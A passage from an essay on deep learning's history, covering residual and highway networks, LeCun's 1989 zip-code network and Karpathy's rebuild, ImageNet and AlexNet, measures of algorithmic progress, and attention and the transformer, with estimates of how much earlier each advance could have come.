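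Schmidhuber regards the residual network as a version of the highway network and traces both to 1991, a case he made again with a timeline in *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025). Fixing both gates at 1 does give the residual formula, but the highway networks that his group trained used *C* = 1 − *T*, so both gates could not be 1 at once. The residual paper describes highway networks as "concurrent" work, which favours the residual paper because highway networks appeared seven months earlier. It also objects, fairly, that they had not shown better accuracy at extreme depth. On handwritten digits, a highway network with 100 layers had a loss more than 100 times lower than a plain network of the same size, but it did about as well as much shallower ones.

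Both groups acknowledged older shortcut connections. Some 1990s textbooks describe networks with an extra connection straight from input to output. The highway group has the better claim to having built the first very deep networks of this kind, while the Microsoft group found a simpler form and showed that the depth was useful. Since the two designs appeared so close together, losing either group would probably have delayed the field by less than a year.

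### Why backpropagation had disappointed

By the 1990s many machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation because it seemed unable to make good use of many hidden layers. In the lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton later said that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions. He gave four reasons for the failure: the labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, "we initialized the weights in a stupid way", and the units had the wrong nonlinearity. The factors are very rough, and another set of slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, gives hundreds for the data and thousands for the computers and omits the nonlinearity.

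Only the last two reasons are about ideas, so it matters how much they contributed. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) provides the best test. Cireşan and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights by ordinary backpropagation, with no pretraining. They slightly deformed the training images before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits (0.35 percent), beating the previous record of 0.39 percent, which was set by a network with pretraining. The run took 114.5 hours on a graphics card that did the training calculations about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

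This result is strong evidence about hardware, but Cireşan and colleagues also avoided the two mistakes of 1986 on Hinton's list that concern ideas, using methods that were already twelve years old. Their starting weights lay between −0.05 and 0.05, and their units used a stretched hyperbolic tangent that LeCun and others had recommended in 1998. In a layer of 1,000 such units, these choices multiply the variance of the signal by about 1.09, close to the ideal value of 1. Their way of deforming the images dates from 2003, so only the graphics card was new among the main ingredients. Without it, the run would have taken about six months, or more than ten years on a 1998 processor, which was at least 20 times slower.

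### Was the 2006 method a detour?

Deep networks turned out to be trainable without layer-by-layer pretraining. Hinton wrote in his slides that pretraining is "not necessary for the optimization to work", although it helps a lot when a network has many parameters and few labeled examples. Cireşan and colleagues beat the pretrained networks without it, and Glorot and Bengio found that good starting weights and suitable units closed much of the gap between networks trained with and without pretraining.

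Still, those results came four years after the 2006 paper and partly because of it. Glorot and Bengio wanted to understand why the new methods worked so much better than ordinary training, a question nobody would have asked if pretraining hadn't first shown that deep networks were worth the trouble. Pretraining also suited speech recognition, where labeled recordings were scarce. So it was probably a useful detour. Without it, some laboratories might have started on deep networks a few years later, but Cireşan's group would still have had everything it needed, including its graphics card. Training on unlabeled data before labeled examples later became central to language models, though they used a different method.

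### If these ideas had been known in 1986

Most of these methods take a few lines of code and add little computation to training, so they are the most promising candidates for ideas that could have helped decades earlier. But the experiments that showed their value required a lot of computation. The table gives rough estimates of how long one training run would have taken on the VAX that trained NETtalk and on the much faster Cray-2.

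| Experiment | Operations | VAX | Cray-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM remembering a symbol for 100 steps (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 days | 30 seconds |
| Five hidden layers on artificial shapes (Glorot and Bengio) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 370 years | 17 days |
| Record digit network (Cireşan and colleagues) | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1,500 years | 10 weeks |
| 34-layer residual network (He and colleagues) | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 800,000 years | 100 years |

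The LSTM is the clear exception. Someone could have demonstrated it on an ordinary laboratory machine in 1986, and Hochreiter's analysis needed no computer. But the LSTM still had to wait for data and computing power. Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used it for their well-known translation system in 2014, 17 years after it was published. If it had been published in 1987, most of the extra ten years would probably have been added to that wait.

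Good starting weights and rectified units would have helped small networks too, and a laboratory of the late 1980s could have trained five layers of a few dozen units each, but the extra layers would have improved its results little. In 2010, Cireşan's network with two hidden layers misread 49 test digits, compared with 35 for the much larger one with five. Large networks got below 1 percent error in less than two hours on the graphics card, which would have taken about two months on a 1998 processor. A patient group could have done that around 2000, but the result would not have impressed many people, since a network with a single hidden layer reached 0.70 percent error in 2003.

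The larger effect might have been on what researchers believed. If deep networks had trained reliably in 1990, fewer researchers would have concluded that backpropagation could not train networks with many layers, and more of them might have been ready when graphics cards became easy to program in 2007. Progress in speech and handwriting recognition could plausibly have come two to five years earlier, though that is a guess. The gain for photographs would probably have been smaller, because ImageNet did not exist until 2009.

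Inventing skip connections earlier would have changed less. They barely affected accuracy at 18 layers, and AlexNet had only eight layers in 2012. The leading image networks reached between 16 and 30 layers in 2014 and 2015, just as the highway and residual designs appeared, so having the idea earlier could have saved a year or so. A long delay would have mattered more, because the transformer of 2017 has a skip connection around each of its main operations.

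## Convolutional networks, graphics chips and ImageNet: why 1989 did not become 2012 sooner

AlexNet, the eight-layer network that set off the boom in 2012, closely resembles one that Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. Both are convolutional networks that learned from labeled images by backpropagation. But AlexNet is about 6,000 times larger and took about seven million times as much computation to train. The 23 years between them are therefore a good test of whether the field lacked ideas or resources.

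### One filter for the whole image

In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every pixel. A unit that has learned to detect a vertical stroke in the top left corner doesn't help detect the same stroke in the bottom right, so the network has to learn the stroke again for each place. Convolution avoids this by sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computing the same weighted sum at each position.

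For example, a filter with two weights, −1 and +1, applied to a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, gives 0, 0, 1, 0. It responds only at the edge where dark turns to light. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the output becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. As LeCun (2010) points out, shifting the input shifts the output but otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Sharing weights greatly reduces the number of parameters. The first hidden layer of the 1989 network applied 12 filters of 5 by 5 pixels to a 16 by 16 image. Each filter moved two pixels at a time and produced an 8 by 8 grid of outputs, so the layer had 768 units. It would have needed 196,608 weights if every unit had its own weight for each of the 256 pixels, or 19,200 if every unit had its own weights for only a 5 by 5 patch. With shared filters it needed 300, plus a constant for each unit.

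The saving in computation is smaller, because the layer still performs 19,200 multiplications per image. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per example therefore fails for convolutional networks, which use each weight many times. Reusing weights also helps training. In the backward pass, the slope for a shared weight is the sum of its slopes at all 64 positions, so the filter learns from 64 patches of each image.

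Kunihiko Fukushima had stacked layers of this kind by 1979, following research on the visual system of cats, but he did not train them by backpropagation. Schmidhuber (2021), in an anniversary essay about his own laboratory's work, credits Alex Waibel with combining such layers with backpropagation in 1987. Waibel's network recognized speech sounds, and its filters slid along time instead of across an image. LeCun spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, who was also one of Waibel's coauthors, so LeCun's version may not have been fully independent of Waibel's. Still, trained convolutional networks appeared for both speech and images within three years of the 1986 paper on backpropagation. Without LeCun, somebody else would probably have tried them on images soon.

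### The 1989 digit reader

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network to read handwritten digits from mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They used 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing. The network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, with about 1,000 units and 9,760 parameters in all. Training took 23 passes through the images and three days on a Sun workstation, after which the network misread 5 percent of the test digits.

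One forward pass takes about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions, and the backward pass takes twice that. The whole training run therefore takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, only 11 times as many as NETtalk's. A good laboratory computer of 1970 could have finished it in about a week, so a lack of computing power did not delay the use of convolution for reading digits.

By the mid-1990s, banks were using LeCun's technology to read checks. At one point it read more than 10 percent of all checks deposited in the United States, according to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI. LeCun's 1998 version had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. But attempts to apply such networks to larger and more complex images went badly.

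### Rebuilding the system in 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the 1989 system and asked how much the knowledge of the following 33 years could have improved it. The original images seem to be lost, so he took the same number of digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and shrank them to the same size. He also had to guess how LeCun's group had set the starting weights and connected the two convolutional layers. His version misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original, but made 45 errors on the training digits, compared with 10. The rebuilt system isn't an exact copy, but it is close enough for a baseline.

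He then added later methods one after another and kept each as he went on to the next.

| Change | Passes through the training images | Test digits misread | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 system | 23 | 82 | 4.1% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 87 | 4.4% |
| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 72 | 3.6% |
| Randomly shifted images | 60 | 43 | 2.2% |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 | 1.6% |

The 1989 network was trained to output +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others, and its loss was the squared difference between its outputs and those targets. Cross-entropy instead treats the outputs as probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the right digit. With this change the network made no errors on the training digits but did slightly worse on new ones because it overfit. AdamW is a variant of Adam that also pulls the weights gently toward zero.

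Shifting each training image by up to one pixel in a random direction reduced errors the most. It makes a small dataset work like a larger one. The error count fell further with dropout but changed little when Karpathy tried rectified units alone. With counts this small, a difference of ten errors could be chance, so shifting the images is the only single step that clearly helped.

Altogether the errors fell by about 60 percent. The network was the same size as before and took no longer to read a digit. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* describes this as an improvement without additional compute, which isn't quite right, because training took 80 passes instead of 23. On the Sun workstation, training would have taken ten to twelve days instead of three. On Karpathy's laptop, the original 23-pass run took about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. He estimated that a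 modern graphics chip could be another 100 times faster if it processed all the images together. With one image at a time, the chip was slower than the laptop because the network was too small to use its full capacity.

More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291, the old methods misread 54 test digits and the new methods misread 24. The share of the improvement due to data depends on which change is counted first. If the new methods come first, they remove 50 errors and the extra data removes another 8. If the data comes first, it removes 28 and the methods remove 30. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit, averages the two orders and attributes 40 of the 58 errors removed to the methods and 18 to the data.

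These gains would have been useful in 1989. A zip code is read correctly only if all five digits are, so if errors are independent, cutting the error rate from 4.1 to 1.6 percent per digit raises the share of correct zip codes from 81 to 92 percent. The post office and the banks might have automated sooner. But after these steps Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Skip connections and batch normalization help mainly in much larger networks, and a tiny vision transformer did worse than the convolutional network. He concluded that in 1989 he would soon have been stuck without a bigger computer.

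### From digits to photographs

The bigger network needed more photographs than any collection contained in the early 2000s. Fei-Fei Li had already built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories, checking them herself over a few months. When she moved to Princeton in 2007, she set out to cover practically every kind of object, because the vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that people recognize about 30,000 kinds. She took 22,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, collected candidate pictures with Google's image search, and planned to have students check them. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that the checking would take more than 18 years. They cut that to two by hiring people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The finished collection, ImageNet, had 14 million images, and three people had looked at each one.

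Few people noticed ImageNet when it came out in 2009. Li then turned part of it into an annual contest with 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each image and succeeded if one of them was right. The winning error rates were 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. Both winners used support vector machines, which draw a boundary between categories, on hand-designed image features. According to Understanding AI, Li began to wonder whether the collection was more than the algorithms of the day could handle.

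In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the network they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained copies gave an error rate of 16.4 percent, and a version with extra training images got 15.3 percent. Every other team's error rate was still 25 percent or more.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Weight sharing matters much more here than in recognizing digits. The first layer applies 96 filters to a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and has about 35,000 weights. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would have about 44 billion. Nearly all of AlexNet's 60 million parameters are in the last three layers, while the convolutional layers do most of the computation.

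Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. Graphics chips suit convolution because they can calculate a filter's output at many positions at once. The whole network did not fit in one card's memory, so each card held half of the filters, and the two exchanged data only at certain layers. To reduce overfitting, the team used dropout and trained on randomly cropped and mirrored versions of the photographs. Training took five to six days and about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly a trillion a second.

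### Was AlexNet ahead of its time?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compared the result with the contest's earlier trend. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4, nearly four years of progress in one. By that measure AlexNet came about three years early. It came four years early if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error, and six if by the inverse. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of ten years or more, so AlexNet did not qualify. But a trend drawn from only two contests is a weak basis for a forecast, and hand-designed features would quite possibly have stalled at an error well above 16 percent.

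Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory had a fast convolutional network for graphics chips, now known as DanNet, by February 2011. Before AlexNet's victory, it won contests in reading Chinese handwriting, recognizing traffic signs, outlining structures in images, and finding signs of cancer in microscope images. It misclassified 0.56 percent of the traffic signs, while people misclassified 1.16 percent on average. Schmidhuber argues that the two networks were similar, and that AlexNet's additions, rectified units and dropout, helped but were not needed to win such contests. He has an obvious interest in his laboratory getting credit, but the contest dates support his claim that DanNet came first.

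DanNet did not convince the computer vision community. Jitendra Malik, one of the skeptics, recalls telling Hinton that he would have to produce results on the real-world datasets that vision researchers used. Photographs of dogs vary much more from one example to the next than traffic signs or handwritten characters do. Even after the 2012 contest, researchers debated whether the result would carry over to other tasks, such as locating objects in a picture. Experiments settled the question over the next year or two. If AlexNet had not existed, Cireşan's group or LeCun's, which came second in the traffic sign contest, could probably have had a similar result on ImageNet by 2013 or 2014.

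### How much later methods saved

AlexNet used far more computation than its accuracy required. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of later networks on ImageNet and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

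| Network | Total reduction | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in operations per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but only an eleventh of the passes. Hernandez and Brown attribute the savings to batch normalization, skip connections, connecting fewer of the units, choosing the right network size, and using a program to search for the design. They acknowledge that they did not measure each contribution properly. For instance, all their attempts to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization failed, so that method's share cannot be determined.

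The figure of 44 also depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62, and stopping it there would lower the factor to 30. Reducing the size of the training steps smoothly instead of in sudden drops often made the later networks two to four times as efficient. The comparison also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any computation AlexNet saved over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this saving would be the larger part of the total.

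In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a formula to the published accuracy of more than a hundred ImageNet models. The formula predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year. They counted any improvement over the years at fixed compute and data as algorithmic progress. They then divided the improvement between pairs of models among compute, data and algorithms by averaging over the possible orders of changing them, as in the example with Karpathy's digits.

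| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | unchanged |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

ResNet-50 is a residual network from 2015, and ViT-e is a very large vision transformer from 2022. Methods mattered most in the first few years after AlexNet, when everyone trained on the same 1.28 million photographs. Later, spending on compute and data mattered more.

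Their estimate of the halving time is nine months, shorter than the 16 months of Hernandez and Brown. One reason is that Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their target, which is low. An old method can reach a low accuracy with moderately more compute but might never reach a high one, so the measured savings grow with the accuracy required. The interval around the nine-month estimate runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes 16, so the two results do not really conflict.

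Erdil and Besiroglu also found that the new methods mostly made better use of compute and did little to get more out of the data. In Karpathy's rebuilding, however, the technique that got more out of the data helped most. The results probably differ because the 1989 network could memorize its 7,291 digits, while the ImageNet models had over a million photographs and, from AlexNet on, already used altered copies of them.

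### What would have brought AlexNet ten years earlier?

Karpathy raised this question after his experiment and found it hard to name a single cause. He thinks that LeCun in 1989 would have recognized almost everything about AlexNet, and that most of the credit belongs to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, wrote CUDA (Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics chips), and built Google's image search and Mechanical Turk. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did the "final assembly". On this view, the way to get AlexNet in 2002 would have been to support large organizations that gradually improve shared hardware and software.

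The numbers partly support him. The table shows how long AlexNet would have taken to train on earlier machines, with and without the 44-fold reduction in computation achieved by 2019. The speeds are approximate, and those for the two large parallel machines, ASCI Red and the Earth Simulator, assume that a network could use a tenth of the speed measured on a standard test.

| Machine | Operations per second | As in 2012 | With 2019 methods |
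|---|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 | 250,000 | 60,000 years | 1,400 years |
| Cray-2, 1985 | 1 billion | 15 years | 4 months |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 100 billion | 8 weeks | 30 hours |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | 3.6 trillion | 36 hours | 50 minutes |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days | 3 hours |

An ordinary laboratory could not have done this in 2002. Even at an optimistic billion operations a second, a desktop computer would have needed as long as the Cray-2. With the methods of 2019, the same desktop could have finished in four months. That 44-fold reduction in computation equals about eleven years of hardware progress at the original pace of Moore's law, which gave an 11-fold gain over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied. In principle, better ideas could therefore have made up for nearly the whole ten years.

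But researchers with such a desktop would still have lacked photographs to train on. Karpathy counts the data as infrastructure. Image search and Mechanical Turk certainly were, but ImageNet itself was a bet that one researcher, Li, made against advice. She later said that "pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data." A mentor told her that she was leaping too far ahead of the field, and the project strained her budget for two years.

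Mechanical Turk also seems to have been less essential to AlexNet than to ImageNet, because the contest used only about a tenth of ImageNet's images. At the students' pace, checking that tenth would have taken about two years. Google's image search opened in 2001 with some 250 million images, so a determined group could perhaps have assembled the contest's photographs by 2004 or 2005. Nobody tried, because the best methods of the time would have gained little from a million examples.

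CUDA was a much more expensive bet, made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell graphics chips to scientists for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Investors disliked the plan. Understanding AI reports that Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent by the end of 2008 and that downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009. Hinton told Nvidia that he had just advised a thousand researchers to buy its cards and asked for a free one, but the company refused.

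Neural networks would probably have moved to graphics chips before long even if Huang had given up on CUDA. Schmidhuber lists a 2004 project that used a graphics chip to speed up an ordinary neural network by a factor of 20, and a 2006 project that sped up a small convolutional network by a factor of 4. Both came before CUDA was in general use, and they were laborious because programmers had to express every calculation as if it were drawing a picture. With newer chips and CUDA, Cireşan's group reached a factor of 60 in 2011. Without CUDA, AlexNet might have come only a few years later, since the chips would have kept improving for games. It was luck that convolution ran so well on them, the kind of accident that people in the field call a hardware lottery.

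### Why nobody used a supercomputer

According to the table's Earth Simulator row, a government machine could have trained AlexNet in 36 hours in 2002, yet the field waited for graphics chips made for video games. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft passage for the annual newsletter *2019 News*, the pseudonymous essayist gwern describes a Catch-22. With the right techniques, someone could have produced an impressive demonstration on existing supercomputers, which would have justified further investment. But finding those techniques required running many prototypes that failed, and nobody would give supercomputer time to a long series of failures, so the techniques had to wait until failed experiments cost almost nothing.

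gwern also argues that skeptics had some reason for doubt. With little data and compute, researchers get the best results by building in knowledge by hand. General methods that learn everything from examples do worst under those conditions, even if they would win at a larger scale. They therefore attract little funding, which keeps them small and their results poor. gwern concludes that neural networks would not have triumphed in the 1970s in any alternate history, and that introducing convolution in that decade would have sped up progress only a little.

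Karpathy's experiment suggests how much computing time trial and error would have taken. The five versions in the first table add up to 209 passes through the data, which would have taken the Sun workstation about four weeks. Someone who knew exactly what to try could have done that in 1989, but discovering it would have taken perhaps a hundred runs, or most of a year on one machine. That was feasible for digits, and digit readers did improve steadily through the 1990s. For photographs, a hundred runs of AlexNet would have occupied the whole Earth Simulator, a machine built to study the climate, for five months. The count of 44 also leaves out this experimentation. It covers only the final training run, but EfficientNet was designed using a program that trained and compared a large number of candidate networks first.

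The argument's weak point is that AlexNet needed few new techniques. DanNet won its contests without rectified units or dropout, using methods that were mostly available by the late 1990s, and Cireşan's plain network of 2010 relied on starting weights and units from 1998. Researchers could also have done much of the searching on small images and saved the large machine for the last few runs. The estimate of a hundred failures at full size is therefore probably too high. gwern is more convincing in arguing that researchers lacked a reason to expect the same network to suddenly do well on photographs when it was a thousand times larger, and that small experiments could not easily have given them one.

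More confidence in large convolutional networks could have produced AlexNet's result two or three years sooner, even if the photographs and graphics cards had arrived no earlier. Programmable cards were on sale from 2007 and ImageNet was available from 2009, so a team could have matched the result around 2010 by using more of the slower cards then available. Getting there seven or eight years early would have required a sponsor to pay for a million labeled photographs and months on one of the world's fastest computers, for a method that had been disappointing on photographs since the early 1990s. That was physically possible, but most of Li's colleagues were unconvinced even by her proposal to collect the photographs.

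## Attention and the transformer: how they work and whether they could have come sooner

By 2014 neural networks could recognize photographs, and several groups were trying to make them translate. The usual design joined two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read the source sentence word by word and produced a single vector, which is a list of numbers. The decoder had to write the whole translation from that vector. The vector was the same length for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty, and the translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer.

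Attention appeared in September 2014, and the transformer, which keeps attention but drops recurrence, followed in June 2017. That gap is much shorter than the ones for backpropagation and convolution, so the transformer could have come many years earlier only if somebody could have started the whole sequence sooner.

### Soft attention

Dzmitry Bahdanau came to Yoshua Bengio's laboratory as an intern and doubted that a sentence would fit into one vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for every source word instead, and let the decoder draw on all of them. Two recurrent networks read the sentence, one forward and one backward, and their states at word *j* together form the vector *h*ⱼ. Before the decoder writes word *i* of the translation, a small network compares the decoder's state with each *h*ⱼ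 and produces a score *e*ᵢⱼ. The decoder then receives a weighted average:

$$c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The formula for the weights is the softmax. It makes every weight positive and makes them add up to 1.

The attention is "soft" because every source word gets some weight. The weighted average changes smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest of the model, and people don't have to mark which English word matches which French one. If the network picked exactly one word instead, the slope would be zero almost everywhere, as with the step functions of the 1960s, and backpropagation couldn't use it to adjust the scores. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put the most weight on "Area" to write "zone", then moved back through the English phrase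 one word at a time.

Translation researchers measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches human translations. On English to French, the network without attention scored 17.8 and the one with attention 26.8, after about five days of training each. Longer training raised the second score to 28.5. Even an attention network trained only on sentences of up to 30 words beat the network without attention trained on sentences of up to 50. Moses, the standard system built from tables of phrases, still scored higher, at 33.3, but the networks had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the attention network scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6.

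### Queries, keys and values

Bahdanau's attention was an addition to a recurrent network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent network and let each token collect information directly from the other tokens of its own sentence, which is known as self-attention. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. A token's query determines what it collects, its key determines which queries it matches, and its value is the information that it supplies. If *Q*, *K* and *V* hold these vectors for all the tokens, one per row, and each key has *d* numbers, then

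$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In the three-token text "the river bank", training might give "bank" the query (2, 1, 0, 0). The model scores each token by multiplying the query and that token's key number by number and adding up the products. The key for "river" begins with 1 and 2, so its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
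|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |

The output for "bank" is (6.7, 2.4), the weighted average of the values. Most of it comes from "river", so later layers can distinguish this bank from one that lends money. The other two tokens go through the same calculation with their own queries, and one matrix multiplication, *QK*ᵀ, produces all nine scores.

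Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores moderate. In the actual network *d* is 64, so if the numbers in a query and a key are random with variance 1, their score has variance 64 and a typical size of 8. A difference of 8 between two scores gives one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other. In that range the softmax is almost flat, and training stalls for the same reason as with a saturated sigmoid. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this was why unscaled products had done badly in large networks.

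### Heads, positions and layers

A single weighted average blurs together everything a token needs to collect, so the transformer runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own smaller queries, keys and values, which keeps the total computation about the same as for one large head. In English-to-German translation tests, a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 very small heads also did slightly worse than eight.

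Attention by itself ignores word order, so "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat" contain the same keys and values. To fix this, the transformer adds a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector, with a different pattern for each position. Learned position vectors worked just as well.

After attention, each token passes separately through a small network with 2,048 rectified units. Skip connections go around both steps, and a normalization step keeps the numbers at a steady size. The encoder and decoder each have six such layers, and every decoder layer has an extra attention step over the encoder's output, as in Bahdanau's design. A mask in the decoder gives later positions a weight of zero, so the network cannot copy the word it is supposed to predict. Vaswani and colleagues trained the model with Adam and dropout, and leaving out dropout lowered the score by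 1.2 BLEU. Most of the parts other than attention came from the earlier work on making deep networks trainable.

### What recurrence cost

A recurrent network cannot process word 50 until it has finished word 49, so many of a graphics chip's thousands of arithmetic units are idle while the network works through a sentence. Self-attention processes all positions at once. The decoder can also do this during training, because the correct translation is already known and a mask hides later words from each position. When it translates a new sentence, it still has to generate one token at a time.

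Removing recurrence also shortens the path between distant words. A recurrent network has to retain information from the first word of a 50-word sentence through 49 steps for it to reach the last word, whereas self-attention passes it in one step.

In exchange, every token needs a score for every other token. For *n* tokens with vectors of *d* numbers, computing attention takes on the order of *n*²*d* operations, while a recurrent layer takes *nd*². With 50 tokens and 512 numbers per vector, that is 1.3 million operations against 13 million, so the *n*² term hardly mattered for translating single sentences. With 10,000 tokens, it is 51 billion against 2.6 billion, and each doubling of the length quadruples the operations for attention. These figures leave out the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, each of which takes another *nd*² operations.

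### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model with 65 million parameters for 12 hours and a big one with 213 million for three and a half days, both on eight Nvidia P100 chips.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute, German | Training compute, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
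| Facebook's convolutional system | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Several convolutional systems combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On German, the base model beat the best earlier combination with one twenty-third of the compute. On French, where there were eight times as many sentence pairs to learn from, it scored lower than all the others in the table, and only the big model set a record. (The paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. The lower figure would still beat every earlier single system, but not the combined one.)

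The compute figures are training time multiplied by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each chip, so they measure machine time. An architecture that keeps its chips busy finishes the same work sooner and gets a lower figure, which is appropriate if the question is what a laboratory could afford.

### From 2014 to 2017

Attention soon spread beyond matching words between languages. The Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a network that reads from and writes to a separate memory through several heads (Fleuret, *Attention for Memory and Sequence Translation*). End-to-end memory networks, which followed in 2015, answered simple questions about a text by applying attention to it several times in a row. A 2016 version stored separate keys and values.

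The next step was to remove recurrence. In 2016 Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues used attention within a single sentence, now called self-attention, but still inside an LSTM. That June, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues removed the LSTM in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. Their network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If Bob can't sleep because of the thunder and lightning, then "It is sunny outside" is false, and matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" is enough to show the contradiction. The network matched words by attention, compared the matched pairs and added up the results. It ignored word order, yet it was right 86.3 percent of the time, the same as the best LSTM system, with about a ninth of the parameters. Adding self-attention raised this to 86.8 percent. They also pointed out that the network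 could process all the positions in parallel.

Facebook was removing recurrence from translation by another route. In November 2016, Gehring, Auli and colleagues replaced the recurrent encoder with convolutions and almost matched a very deep LSTM system (*A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*). In May 2017, one month before the transformer paper came out, they replaced the decoder as well (*Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*). The new system had position vectors, skip connections and attention in every decoder layer, with scores computed by multiplying vectors, as in the transformer. It beat Google's LSTM system and translated about ten times faster. Within a sentence it used convolution instead of self-attention, so six layers with filters five words wide could combine information from only 25 words.

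According to a note in the transformer paper, Jakob Uszkoreit, one of Parikh's coauthors, proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. The article *Transformers* relates that Noam Shazeer, a Google veteran, overheard Uszkoreit and Vaswani talking about the idea in a hallway. Shazeer joined and contributed the scaling by √*d*, the multiple heads and the wave patterns that encode position. Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". At a later NVIDIA event, Llion Jones recalled that the team had started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and "to our surprise it started ..."

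These accounts describe a lot of tinkering around one clear idea, which had already worked on a smaller problem a year before. Given how close Facebook was, I would not put much weight on the chance hallway meeting as a reason the transformer exists.

### The fast weight networks of 1991
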